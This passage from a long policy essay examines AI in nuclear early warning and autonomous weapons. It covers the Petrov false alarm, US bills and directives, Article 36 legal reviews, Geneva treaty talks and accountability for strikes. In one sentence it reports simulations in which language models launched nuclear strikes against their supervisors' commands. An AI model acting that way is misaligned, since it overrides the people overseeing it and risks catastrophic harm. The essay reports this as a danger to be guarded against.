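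Petrov was supposed to report an attack up the chain of command, which led to the general staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Soviet leaders seriously feared an American first strike at the time, and three weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner. Petrov reported a malfunction rather than an attack, then had to wait several minutes to find out whether he was right.

He later gave several reasons. He had learned to expect an American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and five made no sense. The system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. Staff watching the satellite images saw no missile, and the ground radars detected nothing, although it was too early for them to settle the matter. He also said he had been far from certain. Investigators eventually concluded that sunlight reflected off high clouds had registered on the satellite as rocket exhaust.

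Retellings have exaggerated Petrov's story. He had no power to launch anything, and the general staff might well have waited for radar confirmation before advising Andropov. But he stopped the first step in a process that would have put frightened leaders under great pressure.

Some invented numbers show why his doubt was reasonable. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given night was one in 100,000, and the system raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If it never missed a real attack, the odds that an alarm was real were 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. The small number of missiles lowered the odds further. If five missiles were fifty times likelier in a false alarm than in a real attack, the odds fell to 1 to 5,000. The computer's "highest" rating described how well the signal matched a missile launch and did not factor in how rarely anyone starts a nuclear war.

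His reasoning would have failed against a different error. On 9 November 1979 a training exercise got into the live computers of the American warning system, and the screens displayed the kind of massive Soviet attack that officers expected. They discovered the mistake by checking directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. Officers need another source of evidence to catch a plausible error like this one, although good judgment may be enough to catch an implausible one.

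### Would AI leave room for the same doubt?

The Soviet system was already automated in 1983, and a computer had identified the launches, but the design still left Petrov room to doubt it. He could look at the satellite data and the radar reports separately, and he had the authority to call a warning false, even if his instructions suggested otherwise. He was also an engineer who had helped write the system's operating instructions, and he knew it was immature.

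Modern software could take away each of these even with him still at his post. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American plan to link sensors and commanders across all the armed services. AI would take in, organise and analyse the incoming information, and one of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control. Even if no language model judges whether an attack is under way, a network built to give commanders a single picture quickly could easily merge the satellite and radar readings into one number. An officer who sees "attack, 97%" can't tell whether the two sensors agree or the number comes from one strong reading.

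Such an officer may also lack Petrov's knowledge of how the system fails. If the system is a large neural network, even the engineers who built it may not know. No country has ever suffered an attack with nuclear missiles, so developers have to train and test a warning model on simulations, exercises and peaceful launches. Its confidence then depends partly on how closely the simulations resemble a real attack.

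AI could also make it easier for an officer to doubt an alarm. A model could report that the satellite is facing the sun at an unusual angle, that similar signals have turned out to be clouds, and that no radar has confirmed the launch. Petrov would surely have welcomed such a report on the night of the false alarm. The software could help or hurt, depending on whether its designers design it to give a verdict or to give reasons to distrust one.

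### What governments have promised

Governments have made several commitments to keep people in control of nuclear launch, and American lawmakers have proposed more. These commitments and proposals cover different parts of the launch process.

| Commitment or proposal | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear policy, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision | A president can change it |
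| US–China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political, with no inspection |
| US defence act for 2025 | Weapon safeguards, the validation of orders, and human action in carrying them out | A statement of policy in law |
| Senate committee's bill, June 2026 | Any decision to launch or detonate | Binding if enacted |
| Senator Gillibrand's bill, June 2026 | AI in nuclear targeting | Left out of the committee's text |

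The 2022 US policy has the widest scope. It keeps a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, Common Dreams reported. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar pledge that year. Later texts mostly cover the decision and what follows it.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first statement of its kind between the two countries, and neither gave up much by making it, since no leader is eager to hand this power to a machine. Neither country can check the other's compliance. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for software. Russia, which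 has the largest nuclear arsenal, didn't join the statement, and the last treaty limiting Russian and American warheads expired in February 2026.

Members of Congress have tried since 2023 to write a firmer rule. The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act* (2023), from Senator Markey's office, would have denied federal money for launching nuclear weapons with autonomous systems that lacked meaningful human control, but it did not become law. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a ban on AI in launch or detonation. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that the launch decision should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". This wording excludes machines from the decision, but it also endorses the arrangement in which no second human can refuse.

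The Senate Armed Services Committee then added to its draft of the annual defence bill what the Arms Control Association describes as a categorical ban on using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that other weapons would be subject only to the familiar, looser standard of appropriate human judgment.

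It is unconfirmed whether the nuclear ban survived negotiations. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from its own bill and the House's. In the House version of that text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), no section heading under procurement or under research and testing mentions such a ban. But a nuclear ban would more naturally belong with the provisions on nuclear forces, so this is weak evidence that the negotiators dropped it.

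### What the president is told

Even if the ban becomes law, it will not solve the hardest problem, which is that a human can order a launch because of a machine's mistake. In a hypothetical case, a warning program mistakes sunlight for 200 missiles. A second program estimates that the missiles will destroy the land-based force in 14 minutes, and a third ranks three retaliatory strikes by how much of the enemy's arsenal each would destroy. The president hears all this on a conference call, picks the first option and reads out the code, and every officer correctly confirms that the order is genuine. The launch complies with the ban because a human made the decision and no machine launched anything.

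The president in this example has authority and, hopefully, independence, but very little time and no information that the software hasn't processed. The analyst is in the same position at the start of a targeting cycle, but could ask for another drone flight. The president is also in a worse position than most commanders, because a president may have rehearsed the procedure only once or twice.

The software can produce a wrong estimate without having any goals of its own. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which language models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. A ban on machine launch would deal with that danger, but not with a wrong estimate that people believe. An intruder or a disloyal supplier would also find the estimate a more promising target than the launch codes, which have been protected for decades.

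The 2022 policy seems to address this, because it mentions informing the president as well as executing the order. But an officer who merely forwards the software's estimate would still count as "in the loop", and the policy doesn't require anyone to check that estimate independently.

### Why the committee left targeting open

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would have gone further and banned AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons. The committee's text has no such ban, partly because it draws mainly on other bills. The Arms Control Association reports that it largely follows one that Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced six days after Gillibrand's, with substantial portions of another from Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

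We can only infer the committee's reasons. A ban on launch by machines had sponsors from both parties in 2023 and forbids something the Pentagon had already said it wouldn't do. A ban on targeting by machines could change how the Pentagon works, and the same committee was urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy. Targeting is also hard to define. Planners have used computers for decades to match warheads to targets, mostly in peacetime and with months to check the results. A badly drafted ban could prohibit a program that warns planners of a hospital near an old target.

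Still, a good argument for Gillibrand's ban is that AI could make an adversary quicker to launch, even if the software works correctly. Russia and China put some of their missiles on trucks so that an enemy can't find them all. A government that expects those missiles to survive can wait when a warning looks doubtful. If American AI could track every truck, that government would have more reason to launch before it was sure, and an officer in Petrov's position would find it harder to be patient.

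The ban might not achieve much, however. Intelligence agencies would still look for the trucks, and if a program found one for a conventional missile, a nuclear missile could be aimed at the same location. A rival could not know that the Pentagon kept the two target lists separate.

### The case for better warning

Barring AI from warning systems as well would protect more of what the president hears, but it could also prevent a reduction in false alarms. In the invented example, the old system raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000, or about 11 times in 30 years. If an AI system cut the rate to one night in 100,000, the expected number over 30 years would fall to about 0.1.

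Officers would then find each alarm harder to doubt, and they would be right to take it more seriously. By the same arithmetic as before, an alarm from the new system would have a 50% chance of being a real attack, compared with 1% for the old system. If officers pass on 5% of the old system's false alarms, about 0.5 reach the leadership in 30 years. If they pass on all of the new system's false alarms, about 0.1 do, so the new system is better even if nobody ever overrules it. This would not hold only if officers had been catching at least 99% of the old system's false alarms.

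Nobody could confirm the new rate, because one false alarm in 100,000 nights is one in about 274 years. The figure would have to come from simulations. If the true rate were one in 5,000, there would be about two false alarms in 30 years, and officers who had been told to trust the system might pass both up the chain of command. An enemy or an intruder might also learn to cause false alarms, which would make an average rate a poor guide to the risk.

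A total ban therefore looks too broad, but the case for better warning doesn't justify merging all the sensor data into one estimate. AI could examine each sensor's data, as long as people also keep at least one route from a sensor to the president that bypasses that software. The briefing should state which sensors agree and whether any officer dissents. A ban on AI that recommends or ranks launch options during an attack would sacrifice less than a ban on warning software, because staff can prepare and check the options beforehand.

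None of this gives the president more time, which may matter most. US submarines at sea could retaliate after an attack, so a president can wait for radar to confirm one, or even for the first explosion, and still respond. Supporters of a rapid launch reply that if the president waits, the attack could destroy the country's land-based missiles and perhaps kill the president.

Soviet engineers addressed the second worry with a system called Perimeter, which became operational in the 1980s. If leaders switched it on in a crisis, and it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, it would give a few officers in a bunker the means to order retaliation. Some of the people involved defended it as a way to let an uncertain leader wait, because retaliation would no longer depend on his survival. The designers had considered making it fully automatic but chose to leave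 the decision to the officers.

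## Reviews, tests and rules before a weapon is used

Perimeter's designers decided years before any crisis how much to leave to the officers in the bunker. Governments make similar choices about conventional weapons when they review, test and approve them. The people making these choices have more time than an operator in battle. A lawyer can spend a month on a drone's target list, and if she rejects the drone, she prevents every strike it would have made. But someone who gets a bad weapon past her defeats this check for every strike the weapon makes.

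### The lawyer's review

The main international rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this a weapons review. They ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. The question about aiming is the hard one for an autonomous weapon, because the answer depends on which objects its sensors confuse and where.

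The protocol binds about 175 states, including Russia, China and nearly all of NATO. The United States, Israel, Iran and India are not parties, though the United States has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. Lawyers in each American military service carry out these reviews. Britain assigns them to military lawyers at a doctrine centre, and Sweden to a delegation that includes technical and medical experts. Most parties have never explained whether or how they review weapons.

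Article 36 doesn't say who must conduct the review, and no outside body can reopen one. States don't have to publish the results, understandably, because a good review describes what the weapon can't do. A ministry therefore judges its own weapon, using information from the project team that wants it. If the team describes a drone for attacking tanks in open desert, an honest lawyer can approve it, and a commander can later send it into a city. The reviewer has to consider the expected use, not every possible misuse, so the team has a reason to describe that use narrowly.

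A ministry could also try to avoid the review by arguing that a program that proposes targets isn't a weapon. This is harder under Article 36 than under the American directive, because "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", and a determined lawyer could insist that it covers targeting software. In the United States, however, Hegseth has replaced the top lawyers who oversee those who would have to make that argument.

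### Software that changes afterwards

Unlike a rifle, a drone's recognition software may change every month after it passes legal review. After a year, the version in use may have little in common with the one the lawyer saw. The ICRC advises states to review a weapon again when a modification alters its function, but someone has to decide which modifications do.

Rare errors are hard to rule out by testing, especially if a weapon is updated often. To be 95% confident that a weapon makes a certain error less than once in 1,000 engagements, testers need about 3,000 trials without the error. A weapon that made the error on average once in 1,000 engagements would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Suppose the supplier delivers a new version every month and the test range can run only 500 trials in that time. Even if the error never occurred, testers could be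 95% confident only that its rate was below 0.6%, six times the limit.

When developers update ordinary software, testers can reuse old results for the parts that did not change. Retraining a neural network can change all its weights at once, so testers cannot assume that old results still hold for any part of it. Simulations can add thousands of trials, but only of situations that people anticipated.

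An army could freeze the software after approval, but an enemy who learned its weaknesses could exploit them until the next review. Few commanders would accept that in a war where both sides change their drones every few weeks. The realistic alternative is to review only the large changes, which gives considerable power to whoever decides which changes count as large.

According to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a summary of the Senate committee's defence bill by the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, contractors that use AI would have to file a machine-readable list of the AI's components before winning a contract and report updates within 48 hours. A lawyer could compare the updated list with the one she approved to see what had changed, but she would still need someone to explain whether a retrained model behaves differently.

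### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The American directive is more demanding than Article 36 because it also requires checking whether the weapon works. Suppose the army wants a drone that searches an area for rocket launchers and attacks any it recognises without further human approval.

Officials first classify it. This drone is an autonomous weapon system and none of the exemptions applies, so it needs senior approval twice.

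Before formal development begins, three officials must sign off on the drone: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They have to verify that the design allows appropriate levels of human judgment, and that the drone will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. They also need to see safeguards against malfunction and tampering, a plan for realistic tests, and a preliminary legal review.

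Before the army fields the drone, three officials must sign again, but the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research chief's place. They now need results rather than plans, so tests must have shown that the drone works in realistic conditions against an adversary who tries to defeat it. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, and the lawyers must have finished their review.

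Later software changes require new tests to confirm that the safety features still work. The drone needs new senior approval only if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ enough from the approved ones to undermine the original decision.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, including missiles that home in on a target a person selected;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, by engaging objects and not people;
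- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels in the same limited way;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

All of these still need ordinary testing and a legal review. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review of any other weapon, but not the legal review.

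This procedure is serious because it forces officials to review the drone before the department has spent most of the money, when cancelling is still cheap, and again once there is evidence. Its weakness is that the reviewers aren't independent. Every signatory answers to the defence secretary, and the under secretaries are political appointees. The research chief, Emil Michael, pressed Anthropic to drop its limit on lethal autonomous warfare, so he isn't a disinterested reviewer, though he may be a careful one.

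The waiver also depends on what counts as urgent. A missile attack expected next week clearly does, but a long rivalry with China might also count, year after year, and waivers would then become routine. The department doesn't publish its approvals, so outsiders can't easily tell how often the signatories have refused one.

A defence secretary can also rewrite the whole procedure, because it is policy, not law. In the June memorandum ordering the rewrite, the president told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. By early December there was no clear sign that the department had issued a new version, so the 2023 text is the best guide to the rules.

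### The category decides the review

Tan argues that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. He thinks the definitions need an update rather than an overhaul. The choice of definition affects which of three versions of the launcher-hunting drone would reach the senior officials.

In the simplest version, a drone's software marks a launcher on a screen and an operator has four seconds to tap it. This drone is semi-autonomous and does not go through the senior review.

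In another version, the operator picks a group of targets and a swarm divides them up. This can still be semi-autonomous, because the directive lets an operator select a "specific target group". Six launchers driving in a column are plainly a specific group. "The launchers in this valley" might be one if the operator knows they are there. "Any launcher within 50 kilometres" is a class of target, and a weapon that searches for it is autonomous. A programme manager in a hurry has an obvious incentive to word the third kind of order like the second.

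If no one chooses what the drone attacks, it needs both rounds of signatures. But all three versions may have the same airframe and recognition model, and a model that mistakes cranes for launchers will do so in every version.

The directive has a partial defence against this. Its definition covers any weapon that *can* work autonomously, so a drone with a fully autonomous mode should count even if the army promises never to switch it on. But a supplier could deliver the drone without that mode and add it later in an update. The department should then treat the drone as a new weapon, but this depends on someone telling the reviewers about the update.

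Several bills in Congress would set different rules. A July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), uses nearly the same definition as the directive and would add further requirements. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons as well.

Schiff's approach makes relabelling much less rewarding. But many ordinary guided missiles are semi-autonomous, and if senior officials had to review them all, they would soon be approving files as carelessly as a tired analyst approves targets. It would be better to extend the review only to weapons for which software proposes the targets. That would include the drone with the four-second tap but exclude a missile whose pilot found the target herself.

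### What the Senate committee proposed

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft defence bill. The Arms Control Association reports that the framework would write the directive's review process into law and spell out what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. According to Bloomberg Law, this was the committee's first attempt to regulate the technology. Each of the main requirements would strengthen a check, but a determined official or enemy could still weaken it.

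| Requirement | What it would add | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision by operators, with enough data to monitor the system | Someone can notice a mistake | One operator supervises too many weapons |
| Means to intervene or terminate | A mistake need not run its course | The engagement ends before anyone can react |
| Fail-safes for manual control | People can take over from a faulty system | Operators have lost the skill to do so |
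| Records of targeting data and logic | Investigators can reconstruct a decision | The log omits what the software never showed |
| Tests against adversaries who adapt | Testers find weaknesses before the enemy does | The tests use a predictable opponent |
| A repository of failures and near misses | Patterns emerge across units | Staff fear punishment for reporting |

Most of the framework comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, Coons and Reed's bill in the U.S. Senate. Its full title lists "maximizing autonomy" before review and verification, an order that reflects a tension in the bill. An official deciding on a doubtful weapon would be legally required both to use autonomy as much as practicable and to make sure the weapon is safe. Coons and Reed could fairly reply that a law that only restrained the Pentagon would not have won Republican votes.

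The *RAIDA One Pager* (Office of Senator Coons, 2026) describes another compromise, in which operators must have a manual override until AI systems reach a reliability threshold comparable to that of manned systems. This makes sense if the override is only meant to catch errors, but less sense if it is also meant to let someone refuse an unlawful order, because a system can reliably hit a target that it is unlawful to attack.

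PolicyRisk says the Coons-Reed bill would set three requirements for a weapon that no person continuously monitors. The secretary would have to find it safer than verified alternatives, notify the defence committees and allow 30 days for objections. That would involve people who don't work for the secretary. The provision's value depends almost entirely on whether an objection would stop the weapon or merely be put on file, which the summary doesn't make clear.

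Senator Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, contains some of the best ideas in the debate, though the committee adopted it only in part. It would require regular tests of operators' ability to identify targets by hand, so that they could work without the software. Operators could report an unreliable weapon or a bad interface "without fear of reprisal". Independent testers would attack each weapon with jamming, false signals and other manipulation before the director of operational testing could certify it, and would test it again after any significant software update.

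The most useful provision may be Kelly's requirement for an incident report whenever a system selects a target inconsistent with the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fires. Armed forces would then have to count the mistakes that operators caught as well as those they missed. Those counts would give the share of mistakes that operators catch, which shows whether human review of targets is working and which nobody outside the Pentagon can calculate today.

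The text also has large loopholes. It would require supervision and a means to intervene only "when appropriate given system design", and only to the maximum extent practicable. A company could design a weapon too fast for anyone to supervise and then argue that supervision was not appropriate to the design. Certification would apply only to weapons that can select and engage targets "without human supervision", so assigning one sergeant to watch forty drones might avoid it.

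A statute would bind even a secretary who rewrote the directive, but neither Kelly's definition nor the committee's phrase would require a person to approve each engagement. Small Wars Journal is therefore only partly right that Kelly's amendment would in effect override the June memorandum by blocking the elimination of human involvement in the "kill chain".

Independent testing is the other weak point. The committee would give the Pentagon's testing office more work just as the office's budget request has fallen by two-thirds. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the head of the bill's proposed robotics command would also be the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. This might only mean that the command would run tests under the office's oversight, much as the services do now. But if the command replaced the office, it would be evaluating weapons that it would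 later use.

### What the December text kept

The bill that the committee reported has two sections on these rules. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists them as section 1647, on policy for acquiring autonomous weapons and AI, and section 1653, on human oversight of the use of force. It is unclear whether either section remained in the text that negotiators released on 8 December.

There are reasons to expect that something did. Reed, who co-wrote the framework, was one of the two senators who released the text. The House version also required updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. But an update can loosen a policy as easily as tighten it, and negotiators often turn a firm requirement into a request for a report.

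The heading of Section 212 in the U.S. House of Representatives version of the negotiated text is more encouraging. It mentions deputy directors of the testing office and the "availability of annual reports". The section looks like a response to Hegseth's removal of the deputies and the office's withdrawal of its public reports, though the heading doesn't show how strong the response is. If the section restores the deputies, it could do more for the safety of autonomous weapons than a new definition would, because it would strengthen people whose job is already to say when a weapon doesn't work.

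### The argument over a treaty

American law binds only the United States. Since 2014, states have discussed a wider rule under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The Dutch chair of an expert group revised the group's draft after each round of talks. The 2025 versions would prohibit autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully and regulate the rest. States would have to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", limit the kinds of target and the time and area of an attack, and carry out legal reviews.

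The phrase in the draft combines two rival standards. "Judgement" is the American term, "control" is the campaigners' term, and "context-appropriate" lets each government decide how much of either it needs. Any text that everyone can sign may require this kind of compromise, but the wording would still let a minister call a four-second approval appropriate during heavy fighting.

States met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the group's work. Travers (2026), in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, had described that work as a possible basis for a future instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count of supporters at the midpoint. The convention has 128 parties, so the supporters would probably have won a vote easily, but the conference decides by consensus.

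Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the Geneva talks and rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report on the last day. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or whether it would be binding. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) gives a similar account. Jurist, in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), blames American as well as Russian opposition.

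This goes slightly further than the expert group's mandate since 2023, which was to formulate "elements of an instrument". The states are now to work on the instrument itself, but any of them can still stop it. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, called the result "an empty agreement".

The governments that matter most want different things:

- The United States says existing law already governs these weapons and prefers voluntary commitments. It voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2024 and against one in 2025.
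- Russia also considers existing law sufficient and dismisses "meaningful human control" as too vague to be a legal standard. It voted against the resolution in both years.
- China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. It defines them as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate, and able to evolve on their own.
- Supporters of a treaty, along with the ICRC, want to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to regulate the others.

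China's position shows how a definition can defeat a rule. The ban would cover only weapons that have all of those characteristics, including being impossible to stop, so adding an off-switch would exempt a weapon. No serious army wants a weapon it can't stop, so China would give up almost nothing by accepting the ban.

The American alternative, launched in 2023, is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The endorsing states promise to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train personnel to guard against automation bias, test systems throughout their lives and keep the ability to switch them off. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, which is an advantage over the directive. It has no inspections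 or penalties, so a government that ignored it would face only embarrassment if discovered.

Opponents of a treaty have a strong argument that compliance would be hard to verify, since the difference between a supervised drone and an autonomous one may be a setting that takes a minute to change. Honest states would then give up weapons that others kept. Supporters can answer that the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions reduced the use and trade of both weapons for years, even though the United States, Russia and China did not join them. A group of willing states could agree a similar treaty on autonomous weapons outside the convention. It would make it harder for its members to buy unsupervised weapons, but it would not restrain the countries with the largest programmes.

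### Should the judgment come earlier?

Many defenders of autonomous weapons think the important human judgment takes place before a weapon is fired, when engineers design it, testers measure its errors and commanders decide where to use it. They think the person who fires it adds little, so diplomats are wrong to focus their arguments on the moment of firing.

Checking a weapon before it is used has strong advantages. An operator with four seconds to decide can't investigate anything, but a tester has months and can run the same case a thousand times, enough to discover that a drone mistakes cranes for launchers at dusk. She also isn't frightened or exhausted. If she fixes the error, she fixes it in every drone, whereas an alert operator prevents only one mistaken strike. For a gun defending a ship against missiles, people often have to make their judgments in advance or not at all.

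The objection to relying on checks before a weapon is used is that they move the point of manipulation earlier. Someone who wants to corrupt a thousand separate approvals has to influence many operators, some of whom may refuse or tell others, but corrupting the design only requires changing one threshold, list of permitted targets or set of tests.

The tests are especially vulnerable because the person who chooses them can affect the result without falsifying anything. Take the proposed rule that an override is unnecessary once a weapon is as reliable as a manned system, and suppose that human crews hit the wrong target in 2% of engagements everywhere. The drone does so in 0.5% of engagements in open country and 5.5% in towns. If nine tests in ten take place in open country, its average error rate is

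0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1.0%.

The drone looks twice as good as the crews, and the override can go. If half the war then takes place in towns, the error rate becomes

0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 5.5% = 3.0%,

which is half as bad again as the crews. Every test result was accurate. The mistake, or the trick, was in the choice of terrain. A reviewer could prevent it by demanding separate results for towns, but only if she knew where the army meant to fight.

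Early checks leave more time to discover manipulation than later ones do. Design files record who changed what, independent testers can repeat a trial, and a legislator can ask why the tests included so few towns. These methods only work if people outside the programme can see the files. If they can't, someone who changes a threshold is less likely to be caught than someone who bribes a sergeant.

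Early and late checks also catch different errors. Testers study the weapon, not every place it might be used, so they could not have known that a particular building in Minab had become a school. An operator with current footage and a few minutes might notice. But she can't tell that the drone fails in one town in twenty, because she has seen it used in only one. So when there is time for both checks, testing is not a good reason to remove the operator.

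When there isn't time for a human check during use, as in missile defence, the earlier check is the only one, so its independence matters most. One modest precaution would be to have people outside the programme choose the test cases and keep them secret from both the supplier and the office buying the weapon. This would prevent the supplier from tuning a drone to pass those tests and the buyer from quietly leaving out tests set in towns.

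## Responsibility after harm

A supplier considering leaving towns out of a drone's tests, or a commander considering sending that drone into a town anyway, may hesitate if someone could later hold them responsible. The prospect of blame is therefore also a check on anyone who expects to answer for a strike, even when nobody present is willing to object.

Punishment depends on several steps all succeeding, so this check is easy to weaken. After an unlawful strike, someone must investigate, the records must show who decided what, a prosecutor must bring charges and a court must convict. Suppose each step has a 50% chance of happening once the previous one has. The commander's risk of conviction is then 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and someone could bring it to zero just by losing the records. Disgrace or a ruined career may require only the investigation and the records, which makes the records even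 more important.

### When a commander is liable

Command responsibility is a commander's criminal liability for crimes by subordinates that he or she should have prevented or punished. The United States hanged the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita on this basis in 1946, for his troops' massacres in the Philippines. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) requires, in essence, that the commander:

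- had effective control over the subordinates, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish their crimes;
- knew, or should have known, that they were committing crimes or were about to;
- failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crimes, or to refer them for investigation.

Suppose targeting software marks a bakery as an arms depot. A lieutenant has forty seconds to review the proposal and approves it, and the strike kills thirty people. Her colonel has effective control over her, since he can replace her, report her or order her to slow down. He has no such control over the company that trained the model.

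If weekly reports told a commander that reviewers missed most of the software's errors, a prosecutor could argue that he knew what would happen. If the unit never counted those errors, a court applying a "should have known" standard can at least ask why not. Some courts have required proof that the commander actually knew, which gives commanders a reason to stay ignorant. At the trial of Captain Ernest Medina, William Calley's commander at My Lai, the judge told the jury that it could convict Medina only if he had actually known of the killings, and the jury acquitted him.

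The colonel could also have allowed more time per target, or called in investigators after the strike. But the law doesn't require the impossible. In 2018 the ICC's appeals judges acquitted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of controlling troops in another country.

But the case against the colonel may fail before a court considers any of this, because command responsibility requires a subordinate's crime. Software can't commit a crime, and the lieutenant probably didn't either. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and she believed she was hitting a depot. Some tribunals have accepted recklessness in place of intent, but not ordinary carelessness.

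Prosecutors could charge a person for their own conduct if they knowingly set a targeting threshold so loose that the attacks became indiscriminate. Armies can also punish negligence as dereliction of duty, but the penalties are usually much lighter. So a unit of honest people with bad software could kill many civilians without anyone committing a war crime.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that for some weapons the gap is moral as well as legal. His argument runs roughly as follows:

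1. Fighting justly requires that we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths a weapon causes.
2. If a weapon learns and makes its own choices, its programmers aren't fairly responsible for them, provided they warned the buyer of the risk.
3. The commander isn't fairly responsible either, because he can't control or predict those choices.
4. The machine isn't responsible, because holding it responsible would mean being able to punish it, and it can't suffer.
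5. Nobody else is a candidate.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control fully but aren't responsible in the way adults are. He means machines far more independent than the Harpy.

One objection to the premise about the commander is that a commander who can't predict what a weapon will do usually knows this, and chooses to send it towards a town anyway. Sparrow anticipates this objection. He accepts that commanders are responsible for artillery shells that go astray, but thinks holding them responsible becomes less fair the more autonomous the weapon is. Yet we can blame the commander for taking the risk even if he didn't choose each victim, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven blame the drunk driver for drinking. This argument fails if somebody lied to the commander about the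 risk.

Sparrow's list of candidates also omits the state. Under international law, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, even if no individual was at fault. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, and the captain later received a medal for his time in command. Such payments matter to families, but because taxpayers fund them, they give future commanders little reason to take care.

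Others would divide responsibility among the programmers, testers, officials and commanders who contributed to the harm. Most disasters do happen through the actions of several people, but criminal courts convict each person for what that person did and intended. If many people each made a small part of the mistake, they may all escape conviction. Shared responsibility therefore works better as a basis for dismissing people and ending contracts than for sending people to prison.

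Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reject the requirement that someone be to blame for every death. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), they compare weapons to bridges, which engineers build to a tolerable risk of failure. If a sound bridge collapses in a freak storm, perhaps nobody is to blame, but that doesn't make it wrong to build bridges. Someone must still be responsible for setting the tolerance and making sure the bridge meets it. This seems the best of the replies, and it implies that most responsibility gaps are avoidable, because an army can name in advance the person who accepts a weapon's error rate. But it helps little if the army can't measure that rate.

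### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish worries instead about the wrong person taking the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because a light on their panel showed only that the signal to close had gone out. Early accounts still put much of the blame on the operators. The navy's first verdict on the crew of the *McCain* was similar.

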